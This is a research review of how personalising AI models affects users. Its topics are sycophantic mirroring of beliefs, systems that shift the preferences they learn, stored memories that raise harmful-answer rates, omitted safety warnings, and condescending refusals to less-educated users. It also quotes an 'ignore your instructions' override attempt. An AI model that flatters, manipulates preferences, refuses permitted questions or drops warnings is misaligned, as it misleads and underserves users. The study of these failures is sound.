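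Suppose a user wants to find the rule behind some numbers. She thinks "even numbers" and "any whole numbers" are equally likely, and the correct rule is "any whole numbers". If she sees five random examples, there is a 97% chance that at least one will be odd, which rules out "even numbers". An assistant that picks examples to fit her guess of "even numbers" will give her five even numbers. All five fit the correct rule too, but if she takes them for random examples, she will calculate odds of 32 to 1 in favour of the wrong one.

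In the paper's experiment, an ordinary GPT chatbot had much the same effect on people as one instructed to supply confirming evidence. The average confidence of the 105 people who used the ordinary chatbot rose by 5.4 points between the first and third rounds. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a related model in which the assistant's validation makes the user bolder, and the assistant then validates the bolder idea. In that model, even a perfectly rational user can spiral into false certainty.

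One-sided evidence also seems to matter in politics. For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four models. Short conversations with chatbots that agreed with them made people more certain and more extreme in their views, and chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. A less flattering tone would therefore probably not help much if the assistant still left out facts that support the other side.

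However, researchers had set these chatbots up to agree. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that standard models had no effect in the same study. In their own experiment, 1,500 people each did ten of 30 decision tasks, such as choosing how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. People said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it.

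The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people with opposing leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they used the chatbot than if they didn't. A version instructed to be more sycophantic weakened this effect but didn't push people significantly further apart than using no chatbot. Of 249 experts who predicted the results, 82.3% expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

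This result is consistent with the mirroring model, because an answer that leans towards the user still corrects them somewhat unless the mirroring is complete. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people expect flattery and discount it. In line with this, the chatbot narrowed differences more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users. But most people probably care less about these decisions than about their politics or a quarrel with a friend.

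Experiments on quarrels found larger effects. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments in which another 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after an endorsing reply, compared with 75% after a disapproving one.

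The study does not show how much of this comes from endorsement. Disapproval may have made people doubt themselves, which would produce the same gap even if endorsement had no effect. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval.

### Does the effect build up?

A longer experiment did include a neutral chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters with a chatbot that affirmed their views, challenged them or stayed neutral.

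People who used the affirming chatbot felt more certain than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more than those who used the neutral one. Certainty did not rise over the three weeks. Affirmation also had no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how favourably people compared themselves with the average person. This suggests that part of the gap in Cheng and colleagues' study came from disapproval.

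The affirming chatbot made people feel increasingly understood, and it left them slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral one did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But none of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations, so they couldn't learn a user's views and mirror them more closely over time.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships over five days. The chatbot either remembered previous sessions, had a profile of the person from a questionnaire, or had no information about them. Over time, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful, equally in all three groups. Personalisation also didn't make people accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. After the first session, people were less inclined to follow advice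 from the personalised chatbots than from the non-personalised one.

Much of what looks like an effect of personalisation may therefore come from using any chatbot repeatedly. But the reported results concern people's attitudes to AI, advice and sharing information, not their political or factual beliefs. None of these experiments both varied personalisation and tracked such beliefs over time, so they don't show whether a personalised assistant increasingly entrenches them.

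### Eight weeks of arguing against the user

The longest of the experiments tested almost the opposite of mirroring. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot platform and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them ended with a single openly persuasive conversation.

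The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support for a specific proposal. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the covert effect grew.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. The arguments also had little effect on the people who received them, an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

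This is reassuring about covert persuasion but offers little evidence about entrenchment. A chatbot that argues against its user has to find an opportunity to raise a subject and then overcome the user's existing view. A mirroring assistant doesn't have to do either, because users raise the subjects they care about and already agree with the answer. Users are also less likely to object to mirroring. Velez and colleagues' participants rated the arguing chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, whereas Sharma and colleagues' participants hardly noticed a bias in their own favour.

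An assistant that agrees with its users also has less room to change their minds. Its main effect may be to leave their mistaken views uncorrected, which the Velez experiment could not measure because no group had an assistant that mirrored their views. The experiment did not isolate personalisation either, because people in all three groups could bring information about themselves from their previous assistant. A direct test would randomly assign people either a mirroring assistant or one that answers everybody alike, then compare how far their views move on subjects they raise themselves.

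### When the system changes what it is trying to learn

If conversations can change what people want, an assistant that learns a user's preferences may also be changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) analyses this problem by extending a standard model of sequential decisions. A reward function R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) gives the value of taking action a_t in situation s_t and ending up in s_{t+1}. The parameter θ represents the person's current preferences, which the system's actions can change. The same event can therefore have different values under the old and new preferences.

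Suppose a reader would rate a balanced news summary 5 and a partisan one 4, but after a month of partisan summaries would rate a partisan one 8 and a balanced one 3. A system that aims for high ratings over a year does best by changing her preferences, since it then gets a rating of 8 each day instead of 5. By her original standards, though, she now receives a summary worth 4 each day when she could have had one worth 5. This can happen without anyone intending it, because rewarding a system for long-term approval gives it an incentive to change what users prefer.

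Holding the assistant to her original preferences would not solve the problem, because she might change her mind for good reasons, such as learning something new, and the assistant would then keep serving a view she had given up. The paper compares eight ways of defining what such a system should aim for. Each can either fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

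An agent that tracks preference drift in its memory can't easily tell whether a user's taste changed independently or because of the agent's own influence. If Kate switches from tea to coffee, the agent may write the same note, that she wants coffee, whether she has gone off tea or it has been recommending coffee for a month. The note is accurate in both cases but doesn't record why she changed, and the agent may treat her new taste as evidence that it has served her well.

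Giving everyone the same answers also shapes users. In the mirroring model, a user's views move 88% of the way towards the answers of an assistant that doesn't mirror over 20 conversations. This corrects the user's bias only if the answers are balanced. If they reflect the developer's opinions, the user moves towards those.

There is some evidence that a personalised assistant can entrench its user's biases. Sharma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who used a writing assistant with a built-in opinion moved towards that opinion themselves. Velez and colleagues asked people to discuss social media with a chatbot during the first four weeks of their study. People whose chatbot presented social media favourably became 0.168 standard deviations more positive about it than people whose chatbot gave a balanced account. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101 standard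 deviations.

Whether an assistant should personalise its answers depends on the question. It should give everyone the same facts, but on a contested political question, giving millions of people the same slanted answer could do more harm than reflecting each person's view back to them.

A uniform slant is at least easier to detect than a personalised one, because anyone who asks the question sees the answer that other people get. To find a personalised slant, an auditor has to ask the same question with many user profiles. Wang and colleagues' reversal test is a practical way to start, because it changes only the user's preference.

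## Does personalisation weaken refusals and consistent treatment of users?

Asking an assistant the same question with many user profiles can also show whether it refuses the same requests for everyone and gives everyone the same facts and warnings. Personalisation can change this behaviour through the model's weights or memory.

### Training on one person's preferences

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) use "personalization tax" to mean any loss of general ability from fitting a system to individuals. They looked for it by training reward models on three datasets.

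Dong and colleagues first asked how much room for personalisation each dataset offers. This is the gap between how well one shared model predicts people's choices and how consistently each person chooses, because no model can predict choices that the person would not repeat. If a shared model predicts 65% of someone's choices and the person would repeat 90% of them, personalisation can add at most 25 percentage points. Few datasets record the same person answering the same question twice, so they relied mainly on how often users disagree.

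Their Reddit TLDR data come from the five annotators who judged the most summaries. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models stand in for the users. P-SOUPS has six artificial users with opposing preferences for expertise, detail and style. The table compares a separate model for each user with one shared model trained on the same choices. The safety and reasoning scores come from RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score.

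| Training data | Pairs on which any user disagrees (%) | Safety: individual models (%) | Safety: shared model (%) | Reasoning: individual models (%) | Reasoning: shared model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 92 | 92 | 84 | 84 |
| Reddit TLDR | 49 | 93 | 87 | 84 | 83 |
| Personal-LLM | 87 | 88 | 83 | 83 | 75 |
| P-SOUPS | 100 | 82 | 70 | 77 | 58 |

The individual models lost the most where users disagreed most. The Bradley–Terry loss may explain this, because a choice moves the weights further when the model gave it a low probability. Training therefore changes the weights much more for a user with unusual tastes than for one with common tastes, whose choices the model mostly predicts already. The same weights also score refusals and proofs, so those scores can shift too unless the training data include refusals and proofs.

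Three datasets are too few to establish this, though. Reddit TLDR is more divided than Personal-LLM on a stricter measure, the share of pairs on which at least 30% of users reject the majority's choice (27% against 16%), yet its individual models lost nothing. Eight users also have more chances to disagree than five, and Reddit TLDR covers only summaries.

The name "personalization tax" is also misleading. The shared model lost more than the individual models on every dataset, so fitting models to individuals can't be the main cause. The likelier cause is further training on preference data that contains nothing to protect safety, which may do more damage when users' choices contradict one another. The individual models lost at most ten points on safety, so the paper's headline figure of up to 20% seems to come from other models. Dong and colleagues didn't use these reward models to train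 an assistant, so the scores don't show that an assistant would refuse less often.

Giving up personalisation would also have a downside. One Personal-LLM user agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The shared model predicted 35% of this user's choices, and the user's own model predicted 71%.

### Truthful memories and harmful requests

Memory can affect refusals without any training. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) built PS-Bench to test whether ordinary, truthful memories make an agent more willing to help with harmful requests. They took ten people from a dataset of long conversations about work, hobbies and plans, and used five memory systems to store information about each person. They sent the agents 750 harmful requests from existing safety tests, on subjects such as fraud, self-harm and abuse. Each agent received three memories with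 each request, while a stateless baseline received the same instructions but no information about the user.

An automatic judge counted an answer as harmful if it accepted the request's premise, followed the instruction and gave details someone could act on. The judge agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of 160 answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, with the range across the five memory systems.

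| Model | All requests: no memory | With memory | Self-harm: no memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 24.5–29.3 | 5 | 11.0–17.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 26.8–29.7 | 16 | 16.6–21.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9–24.9 | 4 | 10.1–19.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0–22.2 | 2 | 5.8–12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4–30.9 | 1 | 20.4–39.8 |

Memory raised the overall rate in all 25 combinations. The rise was small for GPT-4o-mini, which already answered many of the requests, and largest for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose rate more than tripled with three of the five systems.

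All five models now have successors, so the rates don't describe current assistants. The requests also vary a lot in how harmful they are, from help with serious crimes to medical advice or dubious advice about a colleague. Many people would want an assistant to answer at least some of the milder ones. This variation is less of a problem for the increase than for the rates themselves, because the requests were the same with and without memory.

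### How a memory can make a request look innocent

Guo and colleagues call their explanation "intent legitimation". The agent uses what it knows about the user to guess why they are asking, and if it guesses a harmless reason, the request seems acceptable. In one example, an agent remembered that a user liked hiking, interpreted a dangerous request as a question about campfires, and gave instructions. Nobody had tampered with its memory or tried to trick it.

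If this explanation is right, a memory should do the most harm when it contains a plausible reason for the request. To test this, Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations about one of five themes, such as illness, loneliness or money trouble. GPT-4o then gave harmful answers more often, mainly in the categories related to the added theme. In other categories, the rate stayed about the same or fell.

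They conclude that the subject of a memory matters rather than the amount of memory, but another of their tests suggests that the amount matters too. When they raised the number of memories per request from one to ten, GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful answers rose from 25.1% to 31.2% with one memory system and from 26.4% to 31.9% with another. Both findings could be true, because a longer list is more likely to include a relevant memory.

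In Qwen3-8B, they also found the direction that best separates the model's internal representations of plainly harmful requests from those of ordinary ones, then checked where the test requests fell along it. Adding memories moved the requests from near the harmful end towards the ordinary end. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, since any harmless text might shift the whole prompt's representation in the same way. A comparison with unrelated text of the same length would be more convincing.

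Some users may be at greater risk than others. Guo and colleagues wrote another 1,986 requests that disguise a harmful aim as something that fits a particular user's life. One user, Deborah, had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant for emotional support. Qwen3-235B answered 15.8% of her requests harmfully without memory and 37.1% with it, the largest rise for any user. But with GPT-4o-mini, her rate rose only from 43.4% to 50.7%, and several other users' rates rose by more. It is plausible that emotionally dependent users are the most exposed, but ten invented histories are not enough evidence to establish this.

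### The detect-and-reflect remedy

In Guo and colleagues' remedy, the agent first checks which retrieved memories could make the request seem justified. It then writes itself a short reminder not to use personal information to excuse or soften a dangerous request. The memories stay in place, so the agent can still use them for other purposes.

They tested this on GPT-4o-mini with three memory systems. The rate of harmful answers fell from 28.7% to 19.6% with MemOS, from 28.5% to 19.4% with MemU and from 29.7% to 24.1% with A-Mem, an average relative reduction of about 27%. The agents' scores on questions about past conversations hardly changed with MemOS and MemU, but with A-Mem they dropped from 30.0 to 24.4 or 21.2 (the paper gives both figures).

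With the reminder, agents using MemOS and MemU were safer than the same model without memory, which scored 23.1%. On the requests written for particular users, A-Mem with the reminder averaged about 15%, compared with 28% without memory. The reminder must therefore do more than cancel the effect of the memories. It probably makes the model more cautious in general, so its success doesn't prove that intent legitimation caused the problem.

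That extra caution could hurt some users. The instructions for writing the reminder include expressions of psychological distress and hopelessness among the reasons to refuse. An agent that followed them closely might turn away someone who only wanted to talk about a bad week. The usefulness test covered questions about past conversations, so it would not have revealed this.

### Knowing the user can make advice safer

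The same advice can suit one person and endanger another. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues give the example of a sympathetic reply that comforts one user but puts a suicidal user in greater danger. A model that knows nothing about the two users can't tell which one is at risk.

The PENGUIN benchmark has 14,000 scenarios about health, money, relationships and other sensitive subjects. In one, a user asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. Six models answered each question with and without a user profile of up to ten attributes, such as age, job, emotional state and history of self-harm. The answers averaged 2.8 out of 5 without the profile and 4.0 with it.

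Part of that gain comes from how the benchmark defines safety. The score averages sensitivity to risk, empathy and how well the answer fits the user, and the judge always sees the user's profile. A model without the profile can hardly do well on fit, however careful it is. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) shows a similar pattern for questions about images. Without the user's background, models scored close to the minimum on tailoring their advice, but noticeably higher on judging the risk.

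In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) scored only safety. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. A judge model then rated each answer twice, once for a generic user and once for a particular person, using profiles written by healthcare and finance professionals. For highly vulnerable people, such as someone with debts, a chronic illness and nobody to help, the judge rated the same answers 3 out of 7, compared with 5 for a generic user.

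Telling the models more about the user helped only partly. When the question included up to five facts about a highly vulnerable person, the rating rose from 3 to almost 4. The facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than those users said they would be most likely to mention, because the two lists were nearly the same. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge against human experts, and a judge given details of a vulnerable person may lower its ratings too readily. Still, the gain was smaller than PENGUIN's, which suggests that a model can make little use of the relevant facts even when it has them.

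An agent can also ask the user for information it lacks. Wu and colleagues built RAISE, which chooses what to ask about next and stops when it has enough information to answer. It asked an average of 2.7 questions and raised safety scores by up to 31.6%. Emotional state and mental health were the most useful attributes on average, but the best attributes to ask about differed from case to case, so a fixed questionnaire worked less well.

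PENGUIN and PS-Bench seem to contradict each other because they test different kinds of request. PENGUIN's questions are mostly ordinary requests for advice, and information about the user can reveal a danger that the question doesn't mention. In PS-Bench, the danger is already in the request, and information about the user can make answering it seem justified. When Guo and colleagues added a description of the user's personality to the memories in MemOS, GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful answers about self-harm rose from 21.8% to 33.0%. Knowing more about the user therefore doesn't reliably make a model more careful, even on subjects where the user's state of mind matters most.

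### Missing warnings

An assistant can also become less safe by leaving warnings out of its answers to harmless requests. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested this with 100 everyday questions and newer models than those in PS-Bench. In one question, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, and the answer should warn about carbon monoxide. Each question has two or three such critical points, and a point counted as missing only if two judge models both marked it absent.

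The table shows results when the assistant's memory included the line "Prefers short, simple answers". The last column covers 20 questions whose answers depend on the user's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. It gives the percentage of answers that chose for the user without explaining the trade-off. Without the stored preference, this happened in at most 3% of answers.

| Model | Critical point missing: no preference (%) | Critical point missing: short answers (%) | Chose for the user: short answers (%) |
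|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16 | 64 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 23 | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9 | 27 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 14 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 12 | 3 |

Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of the answers that left out a point gave no sign of the omission. Someone who asks for short answers presumably still wants to know that a generator can poison them. A short answer can also include a warning. With the same stored preference, Gemini once fitted one about distance into a 23-word answer about the generator.

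Models can also guess at a preference the user hasn't stated. In another test, users mentioned during an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. The models usually saved this as a general trait, and four of the five later omitted critical points more often than they did with neutral memory. Some of that increase came simply from having had an earlier chat. Only DeepSeek omitted critical points clearly more often than it did after the same chat without the remark.

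Cahyono tried two remedies in a harder version of the test, in which the memory described an anxious user who likes brevity and the user also asked the assistant to keep it simple. Telling the model never to leave out important information mostly made it acknowledge that something was missing. Gemini still omitted a critical point in 58% of answers, down from 68%. The second remedy had the model list the essential points before seeing the user's profile, and then write the answer. This restored more of the missing content in four of the five models, and cut the share of choices that DeepSeek made for the user from 60% to 15%. Presumably it works because the preference can then affect how the model words a warning but has less influence on whether the model includes one.

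### Worse answers for some groups of users

It is harder to defend an assistant that changes its answers because of who the user is than one that follows a stored preference, which at least reflects something the user said or did. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short user biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered the misconception questions less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Accuracy fell most when it described someone who was both.

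Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of questions for less educated users from abroad, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users. It sometimes declined a science question because the subject seemed to lie outside the user's experience, although it answered the same question correctly for other users.

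These models are old, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies exaggerate stereotypes. Explicit refusals also seem rarer in newer models, at least for medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) compared four models in nine languages and found that GPT-4o refused 2% of questions in Zulu and none in English. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. In Cahyono's tests, a user's stated identity on its own barely changed the answers.

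Models can treat users differently even when they don't refuse any requests. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models a standard test of how well people understand emotions. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and the correct answer is that he feels joy. The questions are about other people, so the user's own circumstances shouldn't matter. To make sure of this, nine reviewers looked for questions whose answer could reasonably depend on someone's background, and the team removed nine of the 42 questions.

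Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90.9% without a profile to 80.1% with a privileged user's profile and 77.4% with a disadvantaged user's. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 84.9% to 81.6% and 76.6% respectively. Adding either profile lowered Claude's accuracy by much more than the gap between the two profiles.

The bias didn't always favour privileged users. Qwen2.5 7B had the widest gap of the 15 models, and it scored higher for disadvantaged users (65.6% against 58.7%). Qwen3 4B scored slightly higher with either kind of profile than with none. With only 33 questions, a five-point gap is fewer than two questions. The results for any one model are therefore less informative than the general finding that irrelevant profiles changed answers.

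Fang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning two small models on 500 preference pairs in which the better response was correct and said that the user's profile was irrelevant. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy with profiles rose from 53.3% to 63.7%, and its 5.5-point gap in favour of privileged users became a 2.3-point gap against them. But its score for following instructions fell from 59.5% to 55.4%, and the second model's fell too. Teaching a model to ignore irrelevant profiles may therefore make it worse at following preferences that do apply.

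A model can treat people differently even without a profile, because the way someone writes also reveals something about them. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that models' answers tend to mirror the organisation and vocabulary of the user's prompt but remain grammatical. Someone who asks for help with an email because they find English difficult may therefore get a weaker one. *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) found that answers got worse still when the model had information that the user was not a native speaker.

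### Which differences are justified?

A difference in treatment seems justified when a fact about the user changes the right answer or the risk of acting on it. A person's income affects whether a loan is safe for them. Neither income nor schooling changes the answer to a science question, so the lower accuracy and the refusals that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found were unjustified. The fact must also be true. An assistant that infers from one complaint about a parking form that a user can't cope with numbers may needlessly withhold figures from them.

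Giving different people different facts is harder to judge. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) asked models whether the border between the United States and Mexico is secure. Qwen3-Max began some answers with facts about enforcement and others with facts about geography. Users whose answers began with enforcement averaged 39 years old, compared with 21 for the others. Both kinds of fact can be accurate, and a user's age has no bearing on whether a border is secure. But the facts that come first may influence what the reader concludes.

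Some developers treat users differently on purpose. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a safety filter for agents whose criteria depend on the user's profile and current state. Such a filter could protect someone in a crisis from advice that is harmless to most people. It could also block ordinary requests from people it wrongly classifies as vulnerable, and they would have no easy way to find out why.

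Fang and colleagues' review of their questions suggests a way to test for both kinds of mistake. Reviewers first decide, without seeing any model's answers, whether the right answer to each question should depend on the user. Researchers can then change the user's profile and check that the answer stays the same or changes in the right direction, depending on what the reviewers decided. *PReMind* (2026) uses images and personal memories to cover some of the questions whose answers should change. It includes risks that can be recognised only from the user's memories, along with safe requests for which a warning would be out of place. An assistant that ignored the user would pass every check that answers stay the same, but it would miss all the hidden risks.

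## Which behaviours should a user be able to change?

Deciding whether an answer should depend on the user, and which behaviours a user may change, requires value judgements. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk et al., 2023) proposed a way to divide up these decisions, and *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk et al., 2024) revised the proposal for a journal. The 2024 paper pairs most benefits of personalisation with a risk, because the two are often closely connected.

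| | Benefit | Related risk |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Faster work with fewer prompts | Unpaid effort in giving feedback |
| | More useful answers | Over-reliance |
| | Respect for the user's values | Stronger biases |
| | More control over the system | Profiling from assumptions about groups |
| | Companionship | Unhealthy attachment and oversharing |
| Society | Better service for neglected groups | A wider gap between people with and without access |
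| | Room for more worldviews | Polarisation |
| | More people shaping how AI behaves | Malicious use |
| | Higher productivity | Lost jobs |

Kirk and colleagues also list two risks without a matching benefit, loss of privacy and environmental damage. They don't rank the risks by likelihood or severity, and in 2023 they described much of their work as informed speculation. They do explain that inferring a user's traits from behaviour makes profiling and invasions of privacy more likely. Asking for ratings, they say, does more to narrow what users see, because people can rate only what the system has already shown them.

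### Who sets the limits?

The 2023 framework has three tiers. Tier One contains restrictions that nobody may lift, mainly on illegal content such as terrorist material. The model's provider must enforce them. Tier Two contains rules that the provider, or a company building an application on the model, chooses to adopt. For example, an application might have to present several viewpoints on whether cannabis should be legal. In Tier Three, users set their own preferences within the limits of the other two tiers.

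The journal version presents a similar idea as overlapping areas. If C is everything a model can do, L is what the law permits and O is what a particular company permits, then users can personalise

Z = C ∩ L ∩ O,

where ∩ means the overlap between the areas. O differs between companies, so one might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values while another allows only centrist positions.

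The framework is clear about who decides but gives much less guidance on what they should decide. In 2023, the team left open which principles should determine a behaviour's tier. In the journal version, they say limits should be proportionate to the risk, but someone still has to judge that risk. Enforcement is also a problem because anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an open model without a company's Tier Two rules.

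### Four requests

A request for shorter answers belongs in Tier Three. But Cahyono found that models with this preference in memory often left out safety warnings, so a developer also needs a Tier Two rule to keep important warnings in, however short the answer.

A request for "no disclaimers" could cover both routine disclaimers and safety warnings. A user who is tired of reading that the assistant is not a doctor should be able to turn that sentence off, but probably still wants safety warnings, such as one about carbon monoxide. A developer can let users remove the disclaimers and keep the warnings, but the model has to tell them apart.

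The instruction "always take my side" is legal, so each company has to decide whether to allow it. It is reasonable from someone who wants every argument for a raise before a salary negotiation. It works badly as a standing instruction, because it would also apply when the user later asks whether they treated a friend unfairly. The answer could also affect the friend, since Cheng and colleagues found that people were less willing to repair a relationship after a reply that endorsed their behaviour than after one that disapproved of it.

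The framework is least suited to the request "never ask before acting", because its tiers classify what a model writes rather than what an agent does. The request can fall into any of the three tiers, depending on the action. Deleting the user's own scratch files without asking belongs in Tier Three. Paying $1.2 million from an employer's account without asking affects other people, so the employer should help decide whether to allow it, and some payments would be illegal.

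### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives each instruction one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user or guideline. Nobody can override root rules. Only OpenAI can set system rules, which may vary with characteristics of the user such as age. Developer instructions come from companies that build products on the models, and they outrank the user's. In one example, a company has set up a maths tutor to give hints but not the solution. If the student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the tutor should keep giving hints.

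Anthropic has a similar hierarchy for Claude of Anthropic, "operators" who build on its models, and users. The table compares these rules with the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Users can change | Tone and style, even through hints; some other defaults by explicit instruction | Bluntness, swearing, and suggestions to seek professional help if there are no signs of risk |
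| Operators can change | The product's purpose and what users can ask of it | The assistant's persona and tasks, and how much users can change |
| Fixed | Root rules, including those on serious harm, autonomy and side effects | A short list of prohibitions, and some basic protections for users |
| Honesty | A default that needs an explicit instruction to change | Close to an absolute rule for sincere statements |
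| Same for all users | Rules above the guideline level, which personalisation cannot override | Underlying values and character |

The two approaches to honesty differ less in practice than they appear to in the table. Anthropic's rule applies only to Claude's sincere assertions, so Claude can still argue one side of a debate or play a liar in a story if the user sets that up. Under OpenAI's rules, the same requests count as explicit instructions. Both companies would therefore allow one-sided arguments for the salary negotiation. They differ most clearly when a user sincerely asks for comforting falsehoods. Anthropic's constitution rules out even white lies, whereas OpenAI's system gives more weight to an explicit request.

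Both companies also tell their models not to be sycophantic. OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who doesn't agree to everything and may object when a request goes against the user's interests, but respects the user's final decision. Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people and to encourage reliance only where they would endorse it on reflection.

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' behaviour stable across users in different ways. Anthropic compares Claude to an actor who can play many parts while keeping the same values and personality. OpenAI relies more on fixed rules and lets the personality vary. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), ChatGPT users can choose a base style and adjust its warmth and use of emoji.

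OpenAI promises that personalisation will not override anything above the guideline level, but only in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages other companies that use its models to follow the same principle but doesn't require it. A companion app could therefore adapt to its users much more than ChatGPT does, while still obeying the root rules.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and "human agency" (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. The update also removed most of the detailed style rules. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found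 them similar in philosophy and practice. He also objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. When OpenAI tested its models against its Model Spec, it measured 72% compliance for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. All three have since had successors. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

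### Why let users change more?

People disagree about what a good assistant should do, and a single default favours some of them over others. Feedback from fewer than 100 people has typically determined how a model behaves for everyone, which Kirk and colleagues call the "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one of their examples, WebGPT, an early OpenAI system, described mainly Western customs when asked what a wedding looks like. Users from elsewhere had to correct an assumption that other users might not notice.

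Even a good default is a value choice. OpenAI tells its models to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for kindness, truth and human flourishing. Companies also change their defaults. In October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT less flattering for free users and those on its cheapest plan, but left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). None of these users chose their default level of flattery.

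Economists and lawyers had already argued about this problem in other settings. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler argued in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003) that defaults inevitably influence people whose preferences are unclear, so institutions should choose helpful defaults and let people opt out. Robert Sugden replied in *Why Incoherent Preferences Do Not Justify Paternalism* (2008) that unclear preferences don't entitle a planner to decide what people would really want, and that people may value being able to act on whatever preferences they turn out to have.

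Both arguments support letting users change the defaults. They differ on whether a developer may steer users towards what it thinks is good for them. OpenAI's assumption about truth and kindness gently steers users in this way, and Sugden's objection would apply to it. But a developer can't avoid the problem by having no default, because the model has to respond somehow to a user who has expressed no preference.

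### Why let users change less?

The most widely accepted reason to limit what users can change is harm to others. A user could personalise a model to write misogynistic comments in bulk, and the people who read them would have no say. Kirk and colleagues connect this to John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. They suggest that Michael Sandel's and Jürgen Habermas's views together would go further and require personal choices to support the common good. Mill's principle would let a user have an assistant that always agrees with their politics, as long as it harms nobody else, but a developer who took the broader view could object if many such assistants made public debate harder.

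Personalised facts could make arguments less productive, because people need some facts in common to argue well. But this is only a weak reason to give everyone the same tone or examples.

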